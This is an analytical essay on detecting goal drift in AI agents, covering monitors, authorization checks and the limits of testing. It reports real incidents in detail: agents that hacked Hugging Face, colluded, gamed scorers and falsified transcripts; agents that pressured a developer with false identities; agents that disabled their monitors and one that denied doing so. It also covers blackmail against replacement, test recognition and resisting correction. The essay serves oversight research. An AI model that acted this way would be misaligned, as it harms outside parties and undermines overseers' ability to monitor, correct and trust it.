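In one published example, the agent has to turn a computer's volume up to maximum. It finishes at step 4, with a running total of 0.00, but carries on with unnecessary checks. Step 5 adds 0.47, which is too little to raise an alarm. Step 6 adds 0.38, which brings the total to 0.85 × 0.47 + 0.38 = 0.78, and the monitor raises the alarm. An auditor can trace the alarm back to particular answers on the form, which is harder with a judge that only declares a run safe or unsafe. The answers are still a language model's judgement.

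He et al. tested the monitor on 248 runs based on 80 tasks from three sources: OSWorld (desktop software), FinanceBench (questions about company filings) and EICU-AC (queries of patient records). The table shows the results for the two larger of the three models that filled in the form. A "pseudo-consistent" run either only appears to make progress or continues after the task is complete.

| Tasks | Model in the monitor | Drifting runs caught | Benign runs flagged | Pseudo-consistent runs caught |
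|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | GPT-4o | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 30 of 31 |
| OSWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 19 of 31 |
| FinanceBench | GPT-4o | 26 of 27 | 0 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3.5-9B | 25 of 27 | 1 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| EICU-AC | GPT-4o | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| EICU-AC | Qwen3.5-9B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The researchers summarize the drifting runs with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

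F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

For Qwen3.5-9B on FinanceBench, this is 50/(50 + 2 + 1), or about 94%. F1 exceeds 93% on all three sets of tasks with both models. Benign coverage, the share of benign runs without an alarm, is at least 95.8%. That lowest figure comes from one false alarm in 24 benign runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to 21%.

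These are strong results for a monitor with no access to the agent's reasoning, but the drift was artificial. Claude Opus 4.6 produced all of the runs, and in the drifting ones it was instructed to deviate at a chosen step. Natural drift may be less abrupt. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as emerging gradually from actions that each look plausible, which makes it hard to detect in real time. RGE can also miss very slow drift. If an agent deviates by the same amount u at every step, the running total levels off at u/0.15, so a constant deviation below about 0.0975 never crosses the threshold. The runs averaged only eight steps, which was probably too short to reveal this.

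Alarms usually came at the step where drift began or the one after it. An alarm at that point can limit the damage to a set of files, but it comes too late to stop an email. It is also hard to tell from a trace where drift began. GPT-5.4 read a sample of the drifting runs and picked the same first drifting step as the original labels in 63% of cases. El Hamraoui and colleagues built a recovery system that takes a suspected starting point from another detector and works backwards one step at a time. Because drift can come and go, the system stops only after several consecutive steps that fit the task.

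Giving a monitor more of the trace barely helped on its own. Averaged over all the tasks and models, a judge that saw one step had a drift F1 of 28.6%, and a judge that read the complete record had 29.5%. RGE averaged 86.2%, including its weakest model. But the two judges were asked whether the behaviour was unsafe, not whether the agent was still doing the authorized task. He et al. did not test a judge that read the complete record and answered the second question, so it is unclear how much RGE's scoring improves on asking that question directly.

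### Work with no visible end

RGE failed on most pseudo-consistent runs outside OSWorld. In desktop tasks like OSWorld's, the environment usually shows when the task is finished. If the task is to turn the volume up to maximum, any step after that is clearly unnecessary. Questions about financial filings or patient records involve mostly reading, and nothing in the environment changes when the agent has the right answer. An agent that cross-checks a figure twice may be careful or wasting time, and its trace looks much the same either way.

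He and colleagues conclude that no monitor of this kind can reliably recover a distinction that the environment does not expose, and that changing the threshold cannot help. This seems slightly too pessimistic given their own figures. Making the Qwen3.5-9B monitor more sensitive raised its F1 for pseudo-consistent runs on patient records from 18.2% to 42.1% without any false alarms. But it still missed most of these runs, so the missing evidence is probably a larger problem than the threshold.

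The documentation agent's work is of this harder kind. If it stops reading the source code, a monitor would have to judge from the edits whether it is still checking anything. The company could make this easier by requiring the agent to record which source file supports each correction, so that the harness could confirm the agent had opened that file. This would catch an agent that had stopped opening the source files, though it would not prove that the agent understood what it read.

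A simple rule can sometimes detect missing work without a language model. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that sorts a coding agent's actions into phases such as finding a bug, patching it and validating the patch. LivePlan flags skipped phases, loops and long stretches in one phase, and a second model then advises the agent. On Python tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, this raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 21.8% to 34.1%, compared with 28.8% when the second model gave advice every five steps. A similar rule could flag a documentation agent that hadn't opened a source file for a day. But the researchers use "drift" to mean inefficient or incomplete work, which may occur without any change in the agent's goal. They also note that a long search may be necessary.

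Monitors also differ in what they compare the agent with. RGE uses the current task, while Copty and colleagues use a profile of the agent's lasting purpose and limits. A monitor with this profile can flag an action that serves the user's request but falls outside the agent's job. Copty and colleagues tested the profile on more than 10,000 recorded runs from the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, where the state of the environment shows whether an attack succeeded. The AUC was 0.949 with the profile, 0.897 with the agent's raw configuration and 0.843 with no context. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request, reached 0.909.

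The high score without context suggests that many of these attacks look suspicious whatever the agent's job is. Drift without an attacker would probably give a monitor fewer such clues, so the profile might matter more in that case, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

### Two goals behind one trace

Even a perfect verdict on whether the agent is still doing its task would leave its aim open. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone does not determine what an agent wants. They describe an agent by a reward R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, meaning what the agent does in each situation:

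p(R) = π

Many pairs of planner p and reward R fit the same policy π. The agent might be perfectly rational, with a reward for doing exactly what it does. It might have no preferences and a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward. Or it might always choose the worst action by its own standards, in which case its goals are the opposite of what they appear to be.

Choosing the simplest pair of a goal and a way of pursuing it does not rule out such contrived explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these odd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. A more sensible description, in which the agent has recognizable goals and makes recognizable mistakes, is likely to be more complex. An observer therefore has to assume something about how the agent's behaviour relates to its goals, and more observations of the same kind can't replace that assumption.

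If two descriptions of an agent's goal predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, no behavioural test can separate them, but not knowing which is right matters little to the company, at least until someone changes the agent. The more practical difficulty for drift tests is that a trace covers only a few situations, so goals that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere can look identical in it.

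Suppose, for example, that the documentation agent corrects 40 pages in a week and a reviewer approves them all. It may be trying to make the pages match the product, or it may be trying to win the reviewer's approval. As long as the reviewer is attentive and well informed, both aims lead to the same corrections. To separate them, an evaluator has to create situations in which they conflict:

| Change to the job | If the agent wants accurate pages | If the agent wants approval |
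|---|---|---|
| The reviewer will never open some of the outdated pages | It corrects them anyway | It neglects them |
| The reviewer wrongly believes that the default timeout is 30 seconds | It writes 60 and explains why | It writes 30 |
| The reviewer accepts any page marked "checked" | It keeps reading the source code | It marks pages without reading the code |

An agent that leaves an error on an unreviewed page may simply have missed it, so a single result would not be enough to infer its goal. The evaluator should put equally difficult errors on reviewed and unreviewed pages and swap them between runs. If the agent consistently corrects only the pages that someone will read, incompetence becomes a poor explanation. This inference assumes that the agent's ability to find errors does not depend on who will read the page, and that the agent believes what it has been told about the reviewer.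 An agent that suspects a test may not believe it.

Other goals will always fit the results too, such as wanting approval from the reviewer's manager. The company can't rule them all out, so it should test for the ones that would do the most harm if the agent had them.

### What agents say about their goals

An obvious shortcut is to ask the agent what its goal is. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of each run in their hardest setting, which combined a change of goal with pressure, and used a language model to classify the answers. Overall, the stated goals tracked the drift scores closely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had hardly drifted, never stated a goal that conflicted with its system goal. GPT-4o stated a conflicting goal less often than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of its runs.

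This is encouraging, but the answers may add little to the trace. The agent's trading history was in its context when it answered, so it could have inferred its goal from its own purchases, as any reader of the trace could. The simulation also gave it no particular reason to conceal anything. The experiment therefore shows that these agents' statements matched their behaviour under those conditions, but it doesn't show that statements would be reliable when an agent had something to hide, which is what an operator would need.

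An agent's claims that it has finished its work are even weaker evidence. Arjmandi complains that most evaluations score an agent as done because it says it is. The documentation agent's statement that it checked every page is worth recording, mainly because the company can compare it with the list of files the agent opened.

An agent sometimes reveals its intentions while it works. To identify deliberate violations by coding agents, Saebo and colleagues gave a judge model the rule, the original file and the agent's changes, and asked it to classify each step as conscious drift, a failure of ability, ambiguous or compliant. Both the judge model and pattern matching found that GPT-5 mini increasingly repeated login checks against its instructions. For Grok Code Fast 1, pattern matching found some violations in all four conditions of the privacy experiment, while the judge model found deliberate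 ones only where comments gave reasons against anonymizing records. In those cases, the agent had acknowledged the rule and explained why it was overriding it.

The judge can recognize intent only when the agent leaves some sign of it. In the experiment on passwords in source code, an agent breaks the convenience rule by leaving out a password that the rule requires. An agent that forgot the rule would write the same file as one that silently objected to it, so the omission may be deliberate even if the agent doesn't explain it.

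Written reasoning can fill this gap if the trace includes it and if it is reliable.

An agent's reasoning is faithful if it reports what led to the action, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour that matters. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that each property needs its own evidence. Suppose the documentation agent wrongly writes that a source file belongs to the documentation and then edits it. The stated reason may not be why it edited the file, but it still alerts a reader to the edit. An agent's notes may also be accurate but too terse for anyone else to understand.

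The company can test monitorability by planting violations and comparing how many a reader finds with and without the reasoning. It can test faithfulness by changing the circumstance the agent gave as its reason and checking whether the behaviour changes. For example, if the agent writes that it edited the source code because the build had failed, it should be less likely to make that edit when the build succeeds. The results apply only to the model tested, because training can change them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats monitorability as an objective that developers can train for, and presumably other training can reduce it.

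### Evidence from inside the model and below the harness

A model's activations may reveal a new task before the agent acts on it. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) record activations at the last token of the input, once after the model has read the user's task and again after it has also read outside text, such as a retrieved document. They train a classifier on the difference between the two, using examples with and without a planted instruction. Copty and colleagues report that linear classifiers of this kind also work on types of attack absent from their training data. Related methods check for a shift in the model's attention from the original instruction to a planted one, or for signs of unsafe content in its activations.

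These methods need access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually lack. They also suit prompt injection better than slow drift, because researchers can compare activations from just before and just after the model reads a planted instruction. The documentation agent's activations on Monday and Thursday would differ for many reasons unrelated to its goal, including several days of additional context. A classifier also needs labelled examples, so researchers would first need runs in which they knew the agent's aim had changed. Activations add evidence about an agent's aims, but interpreting that evidence still requires assumptions.

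A trace may also omit what a tool did, and operating-system records help with this. If the documentation agent runs a script, the trace may show only the script's name and a message that it succeeded. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions at both the application and operating-system levels. The application record contained the prompt, the available tools and the agent's transcript. The system record contained system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data.

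The more useful record depended on the attack. When a tampered tool secretly copied credentials into a log, the average AUC of ten detectors was 0.586 with the application record and 0.976 with system calls, because the theft never appeared in the transcript. When an attacker planted instructions in retrieved text, the application record was more useful, with an average AUC of 0.906 compared with 0.703 for system calls. Using both records gave the best result for 11 of the 12 kinds of attack.

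The corpus contains attacks rather than spontaneous drift, but what it shows about hidden actions should also apply to drift. System calls would show the documentation agent's script writing to a source file, whatever the script was called, but not why the agent ran it. They also depend on the harness. One detector reached an AUC of 0.87 on unfamiliar kinds of attack but only 0.66 with a different agent and harness. It relied on temporary files that the original harness always wrote.

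### When most alarms are false

A monitor that performs well in a test can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because drift is much rarer there. About half of the runs behind RGE's F1 scores were drifting ones. Let π now stand for the share of runs that drift, s for the share of those that the monitor catches, and f for the share of benign runs that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

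πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 drifts, the monitor catches 93% of drifting runs, and it flags 4.2% of benign ones. The last figure is RGE's worst result. The 93% is only illustrative, since He and colleagues report it for F1, and their monitor actually caught between 91.7% and 100% of drifting runs. Out of 100,000 runs:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 100 | 93 |
| Benign | 99,900 | 4,196 |
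| Total | 100,000 | 4,289 |

Of the 4,289 alarms, 93 (about 2%) are real, so a reviewer would have to read 46 flagged runs, on average, to find one that had drifted. If a test put agents under enough pressure to make 30% of runs drift, about 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real at the lower rate of drift, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 benign run in 1,075. Showing this accuracy with 95% confidence would take roughly 3,200 benign runs without a false alarm. He and colleagues had 80 benign runs. If a second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would also flag 86 of the runs with real alarms and 176 of those with false ones, so about a third of the remaining alarms would be real. But two monitors that read the same trace will probably misjudge the same unusual runs. A check of system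 calls is more likely to make different mistakes.

False alarms are a bigger problem in long jobs. The 4.2% rate comes from desktop runs of about ten steps each, and one alarm is enough to flag a run. If every further ten steps carried the same risk, almost every benign job of 2,000 tool calls would raise at least one false alarm. A company would then have to either raise the threshold and miss more drift, or use the alarms to choose which parts of a trace to read first.

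The folder rule avoids most of this. A program that compares each changed file with a list of authorized changes should rarely raise a false alarm, so the company can investigate every alarm. For the broader question of whether the agent is still doing its job, reviewers could read the highest-scoring runs and a random sample of the rest. The company needs the random sample to estimate how much drift its monitor misses.

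## How much misalignment a drift test can catch

An operator who hears that an agent has passed a drift test will probably take it as good news about the agent's alignment. The argument for doing so is short:

1. A misaligned agent will sooner or later act on aims, or use means, that its operators would not endorse.
2. When it does, it departs from the goal or the rules they gave it.
3. A drift test detects such departures.

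Each premise fails in some cases. A misaligned agent may not depart from its instructions until after the test is over. If the evaluator compares an agent with its own undisturbed behaviour, a fault that has been there since the first step doesn't count as a departure. And a test detects only the departures that it provokes and can recognize. Nor does a departure prove that an agent is misaligned, because its operators might approve of what it did.

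Suppose that a share s of misaligned agents have faults that the test can bring out at all, and that each of these agents fails any one run with probability q. The test's coverage, meaning the share of misaligned agents that it exposes in n independent runs, is

c = s × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

If the operator starts with a probability p that the agent is misaligned, and an aligned agent never fails the test, the probability after a clean test is

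p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

For example, if p is 10%, s is 50% and q is 5%, the probability of misalignment falls to 5.5% after 59 clean runs and is still 5.3% after 473. The extra runs greatly improve the estimate of how often the agent breaks the folder rule, but they barely change the probability of misalignment, because half of the possible faults would never show up in this test however often the company repeated it. A more varied test with s at 90% would bring the probability down to 1.6% after 59 clean runs.

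Nobody knows the real value of s. Counting known incidents can't reveal it, since those are the failures that somebody noticed.

### Faults present from the start

A baseline-relative score misses any fault that the baseline run shares. If a trading agent puts 60% of its budget into the right stocks both with and without pressure, its score is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Menon and colleagues' score, which compares the agent with its prompt, would be 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, exposing the fault. Neither method would expose a documentation agent that makes corrections to win the reviewer's approval, as long as the page needed every one of them.

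Training can produce such faults. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then reviewed the training of the models involved and found that they had been cheating on their tasks for some time. One agent had to recreate a program without access to the original, but it obtained the original anyway, copied it and received a reward. The rate of such cheating rose during the training runs that contributed to the incident. Any baseline run of the finished model would presumably show the same tendency.

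A test against authorization avoids this problem because it applies whether the agent formed its objective during the run or had it from the beginning. Siu and colleagues use the term "agentic misalignment" only for an agent that pursues an objective it generated itself. Their example is a coding agent that decides to copy its own weights to another server to avoid being shut down. This violates two of their four properties, because nobody authorized the objective and the agent has no authority to set its own goals.

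They take the term from Lynch and colleagues (2025), who had language models act as office agents in fictional companies and found that some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Because the scenarios were invented, they showed what models could do under a particular kind of temptation, not how often they would do it. The 2026 incidents took place on real systems and followed a different pattern. The agents mostly broke rules to get through a task, and some were willing to end their own runs for the benefit of others.

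But an authorization check can detect a private aim only once the aim leads to an unauthorized action. The approval-seeking documentation agent would pass until it marked a page as checked without reading the source code.

### The right goal by forbidden means

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by pursuing its assigned goal so hard that it ignores the limits on how to reach it. In the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, nearly all overreach seemed to serve the user's task, so this may be the most common failure. A score that measures only progress towards the goal won't detect this failure and may even reward it.

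In the July incident, the agents' task was to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves they succeeded. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of them worked out within hours how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. OpenAI had no check on how an agent obtained its flag, so these agents could have submitted the flags and received perfect scores. An evaluator who looked only at the results would then have concluded that they were excellent at their assigned job. The agents held back only because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

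This is another reason to score the rules separately from the goal, so that corrected pages can't compensate for edits outside the folder.

### Departures that some would welcome

In the coding experiments by Saebo and colleagues, agents often broke rules that conflicted with privacy or security. An agent that anonymizes customer records after being told to export them raw gets a bad drift score, even though many people would call its behaviour an improvement.

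Whether the agent is misaligned depends on who counts as responsible for it. The manager who wrote the rule may be annoyed, while the company's privacy officer may be relieved. A drift test can't resolve this disagreement, but it can record whether the agent told anyone, which matters to both of them. An agent that declines to export the records and explains why leaves the decision with the company. If it anonymizes them without saying so, someone may rely on data that isn't what they asked for. Even a welcome departure from the rule is worth counting, because anyone who can plant a false privacy warning can cause it.

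In the more troubling reverse case, an agent exports the raw records as instructed, in breach of privacy law, and has a drift score of zero. Drift tests take the system goal as given, so they can't detect a harmful goal that the agent pursues faithfully. Siu and colleagues' framework partly covers this case by treating some objectives as forbidden no matter who requests them and letting higher-priority rules override a user's request. An authorization check could therefore flag the export if the company's privacy policy outranked the manager's instruction and somebody had entered that policy in the record.

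### Resistance to drift and resistance to correction

A perfect drift score may be a reason for concern. Menon and colleagues point out that deceptive or manipulative agents' inability to pursue a goal steadily over a long context currently limits the danger they pose. An agent that never drifts would not have this weakness. It might also lack corrigibility, the willingness to let its operators correct it, change its goal or shut it down.

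Their own test with a changed system prompt gives only limited support to this worry. GPT-5.1, which resisted drift best, adopted the new goal, while Qwen3-235B, which inherited drift readily, did not. Of these two models, the one that resisted drift better was also more open to correction. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to what they fear, because it resisted the original pressure but kept its old goal when the prompt gave it a new one. Menon and colleagues suggest that it may have chosen to disregard the new goal in view of what it had already done, which would be resistance to correction, or may simply not have noticed that the prompt had changed.

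The July incident is better evidence for the worry. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task and used increasingly improper methods the longer they worked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one model, which METR's investigators call a "highly-persistent internal model". Operators want persistence in an agent that has to work for a week, but a drift test that rewards it without checking the agent's methods could select for a model that persists by improper means.

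An agent may keep its goal because it rejects unauthorized changes or because it rejects all changes. To tell which, an evaluator can send it the same change of goal from two sources, one with the authority to make the change and one without. Let a be the share of runs in which the agent adopts the authorized change, and u the share in which it adopts the unauthorized one. An ordinary drift test measures only u. An agent that ignores all new messages has u = 0, which is a perfect result, but it also has a = 0. An agent that obeys everybody has a = u = 1. The difference a − u is zero for both, and it approaches 1 only for an agent that adopts nearly all authorized changes and almost no unauthorized ones.

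The test should include some new instructions that stop the agent from finishing its task. The documentation agent can easily accept an instruction to work on a different folder. Telling it to abandon the job with three pages left would be a better test, because an agent that is too attached to its goal is most likely to resist when it has almost finished.

### Agents that recognize a test

An agent that recognizes a drift test may keep its rules only while it suspects it is being watched. An honest estimate would therefore exclude the runs that aroused suspicion, but the evaluator can identify those only when the agent writes its suspicion down. Suppose the company collects 473 runs without a violation, but the agent recognized 80% of them as tests. Only about 95 remain as evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing. The upper limit on its violation rate in those conditions, at 95%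 confidence, is then 3.1% instead of 0.63%.

Suspicion that it is being tested can also make an agent behave worse. In a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model targeted real software developers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub", the site where the developers keep their code, "is genuinely real". The agent apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report*, however, describes the evidence on what the agent believed as mixed.

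If the agent did think the developers were fictional, its behaviour is weak evidence that it would knowingly harm real people. The operator should still be concerned, because an agent that mistakes reality for a test can do real damage. An evaluator should therefore look for both errors. Evaluators can avoid the problem by placing opportunities for violations in the agent's ordinary work, where little distinguishes them from the rest of the job. For example, a documentation agent will see many genuine failed builds, so an artificial one should not stand out.

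### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three sets of incidents from 2026 show how hard it is to sort real failures into these categories. The largest began when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the test in which agents had to retrieve flags, on tens of thousands of agents at once. Under the instructions, each agent had to use one specified flaw and would fail if it used any other route. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began communicating on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

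The agents clearly exceeded their scope, and many knew it. One wrote in its reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back. One agent decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct.

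The instructions explicitly ruled out other routes, so the agents were not taking them too literally. Whether their goal had changed is harder to say. OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the tasks, but also writes in the same report that messages between agents "caused those models to deviate from their goal". The evidence supports both statements. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as trying to help other agents. These labels, which investigators did not check in detail, suggest that most agents were still trying to pass their own test. Passing had replaced the assigned goal of exploiting the specified flaw, and this probably began in training.

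Some agents went further and gave up their own task. The group wanted to run experiments that would probably ruin the chances of whichever agent carried them out. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried that it would forfeit its chance of success, but agreed after others urged it on. The group's project had replaced that agent's assigned goal, which is goal drift by almost any definition. In a sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent, which had no authority to assign work.

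A baseline comparison could have revealed some of this, depending on what the evaluator removed. Many of the 898 tasks were impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Comparing solvable with unsolvable tasks would have shown a large effect. But if the evaluator had removed only the message board, agents in the baseline would already have been looking for ways to cheat.

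The harness also made a large difference. OpenAI later found that the ChatGPT harness and system prompt its customers use could reduce the rate at which models attacked outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about the product, but a drift test of the product would have missed a danger inside the company, where researchers ran the same kind of model with a simpler prompt and fewer safeguards.

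A trace-only monitor might have done better. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI applied its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, to some of the runs from the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But METR's investigation gives three reasons for caution:

- Agents had altered parts of the record. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. All of those that METR found were small and obvious trials, and they seemed intended to fool the automated scorer and not people.
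- The AI agents that METR used to read the transcripts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One of them described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the act.
- Much of the relevant reasoning was explicit, and a future agent may be less open. These agents made no attempt to disguise what they wrote to themselves.

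OpenAI says that none of the attempts to alter records it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found falsified output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. METR's account is more specific, since it counted the cases and describes one of them. The second reviewer's defence also shows why a monitor needs to know who may authorize what, since approval from hundreds of fellow agents can otherwise look like permission.

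An alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### The UK's 122 test runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) incident was smaller and easier to classify. AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do, it allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. A human reviewer rejected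 the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The goal apparently stayed the same throughout. In AISI's view, the agents did these things because they were trying to complete the task. Nobody had told them either to deceive people or not to. Of the three descriptions, pursuing the original goal too literally fits best, since "solve the challenge" doesn't include leaving strangers alone, which most people would think unnecessary to add.

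A baseline run would have been a poor point of comparison. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope, which looks like the pressure that a drift test applies. But agents also misbehaved in some of the correctly prepared runs, so the misbehavior was partly present in the baseline.

An authorization check does better, even without a written prohibition. AISI could authorize an agent to attack AISI's own simulated network but not someone else's project, so any action against an outside party was unauthorized unless that party had agreed to it. The same would apply if the documentation agent sent an unrequested "correction" to another company's website. A short rule limiting the agent to systems its operator controls covers many cases that nobody would think to list.

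Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, which by AISI's figures occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures shouldn't go into the formulas for clean runs, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. A single early failure can therefore raise the rate in every later run, and an evaluator who wants independent runs has to make sure that agents can't leave anything for one another.

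AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test system, and only then did staff read the transcripts and discover what the agents had done. AISI has since decided to add monitoring of each evaluation as it runs.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases from internal coding jobs that are less dramatic but closer to everyday work. OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system and switched off its security alerts. The agent had been instructed not to send messages on the company's chat app. Three days later, an agent based on GPT-6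 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not.

The agent in the first case may have read its instructions too literally. If it counted the alerts as messages, it could have treated switching them off as obeying the programmer's order, "don't send messages." An authorization check would then have to determine what that order permitted. No sensible reading of it permits disabling a security system, but a language model doing the check might make the same mistake as the agent.

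In the second case, the agent's goal may also have stayed the same, since it is easy to leave something out by accident when copying code. The agent's denial makes this explanation harder to accept. It may have lied, or it may have described its own work incorrectly, as language models often do. OpenAI has not established whether either agent was following instructions too eagerly or trying to avoid oversight, and says it has no satisfying explanation yet. OpenAI has also seen several other cases in which agents started software with the monitoring turned off.

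For a drift test, an agent's ability to turn off the monitoring matters more than why it was off. A monitor that the agent can disable is part of the system under test. An empty log may mean that nothing happened or that the monitor was off, so the company should treat missing records as a failed run and keep the monitor where the agent can't change it.

### Whether motives matter

One reply to these difficulties is that security testing doesn't need to settle an agent's motives. A company deciding whether to use the documentation agent wants to know whether the agent will edit the source code, and an edit does the same damage whether the agent was careless, confused or scheming. Siu and colleagues also argue that alignment wouldn't be enough, because a perfectly aligned model could still mistake planted text for a command or carry confidential information from one session into another. On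 this view, an authorization test covers part of misalignment and also many failures that aren't misalignment.

This is right about whether to deploy the agent, but mostly wrong about what to do after a failure. A clearer instruction may solve the problem if the agent in the chat-app case misread its instructions. If it was avoiding oversight, that would only block one way of doing so, and the company should expect the same agent to find others. The motive also determines how far a result extends beyond the tested rule. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones for the underlying "motives" and how training produced them. Such an investigation differs from a pass-or-fail test, but a drift test can supply cases for it.

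A second reply is that partial coverage is still useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that went through the usual tests before a limited internal release. It then failed in ways those tests had not covered, so OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI also found that models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and training them to remember better produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

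In the coverage formula, every incident that becomes a test raises s a little. But a developer who trains a model to pass the new test may remove the fault or may only teach the model to hide it during that test. If the model only hides the fault, the agent's score improves while the test's coverage falls. OpenAI observed that behaviour also improved outside the tests, which suggests that its training did more than teach the model to hide faults, at least for the faults it knew about. Tests can still miss other faults. None of the existing tests had predicted the July attack, which was under way in the weeks before OpenAI published this account.

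### What each method would report

The table below compares three methods. The baseline-relative score compares progress towards the goal in two runs of the same model. The authorization check compares a log of actions with a record of who authorized what. The trace-only monitor uses the task and the trace to assess whether the agent is still doing its job. The entries are inferences from how each method works and assume that the failure occurs during the run.

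| Failure | Baseline-relative score | Authorization check | Trace-only monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks a rule that a summary dropped | No drift, unless it also scores the rule | Violation | Drift, if the monitor still has the rule |
| The agent adopts a goal of its own during the run | Drift, if progress suffers | Violation, once an action exceeds what someone authorized | Drift, unless its actions still fit the task |
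| The agent has had its own goal from the start | No drift, because the baseline shares the fault | Violation, once an action exceeds what someone authorized | Drift only if its actions don't fit the task |
| The agent pursues the right goal by forbidden means | No drift, or a better result than the baseline | Violation | Drift, if the trace shows the means |
| The agent takes an instruction too literally | No drift, if the baseline agent reads it the same way | Depends on how the checker reads the instruction | May accept the agent's reading |
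| The agent obeys other agents that have no authority | Drift, if its own task suffers | Violation | May mistake their approval for permission |
| The agent protects privacy against its instructions | Drift | Violation, unless a higher policy requires it | Drift, possibly with the agent's reasons |
| The agent faithfully pursues a harmful goal | No drift | No violation, unless a higher policy forbids it | No drift |
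| The agent rejects an authorized change of goal | No drift, if the old goal is still the reference | Violation | Drift, if the monitor knows about the change |
| The agent behaves well because it recognizes the test | No drift | No violation | No drift in the test, but possibly an alarm in later use |
| The agent alters its trace or disables the monitor | Unaffected, if the score uses only the final result | Violation, if the log is out of the agent's reach | Possibly nothing from that point on |
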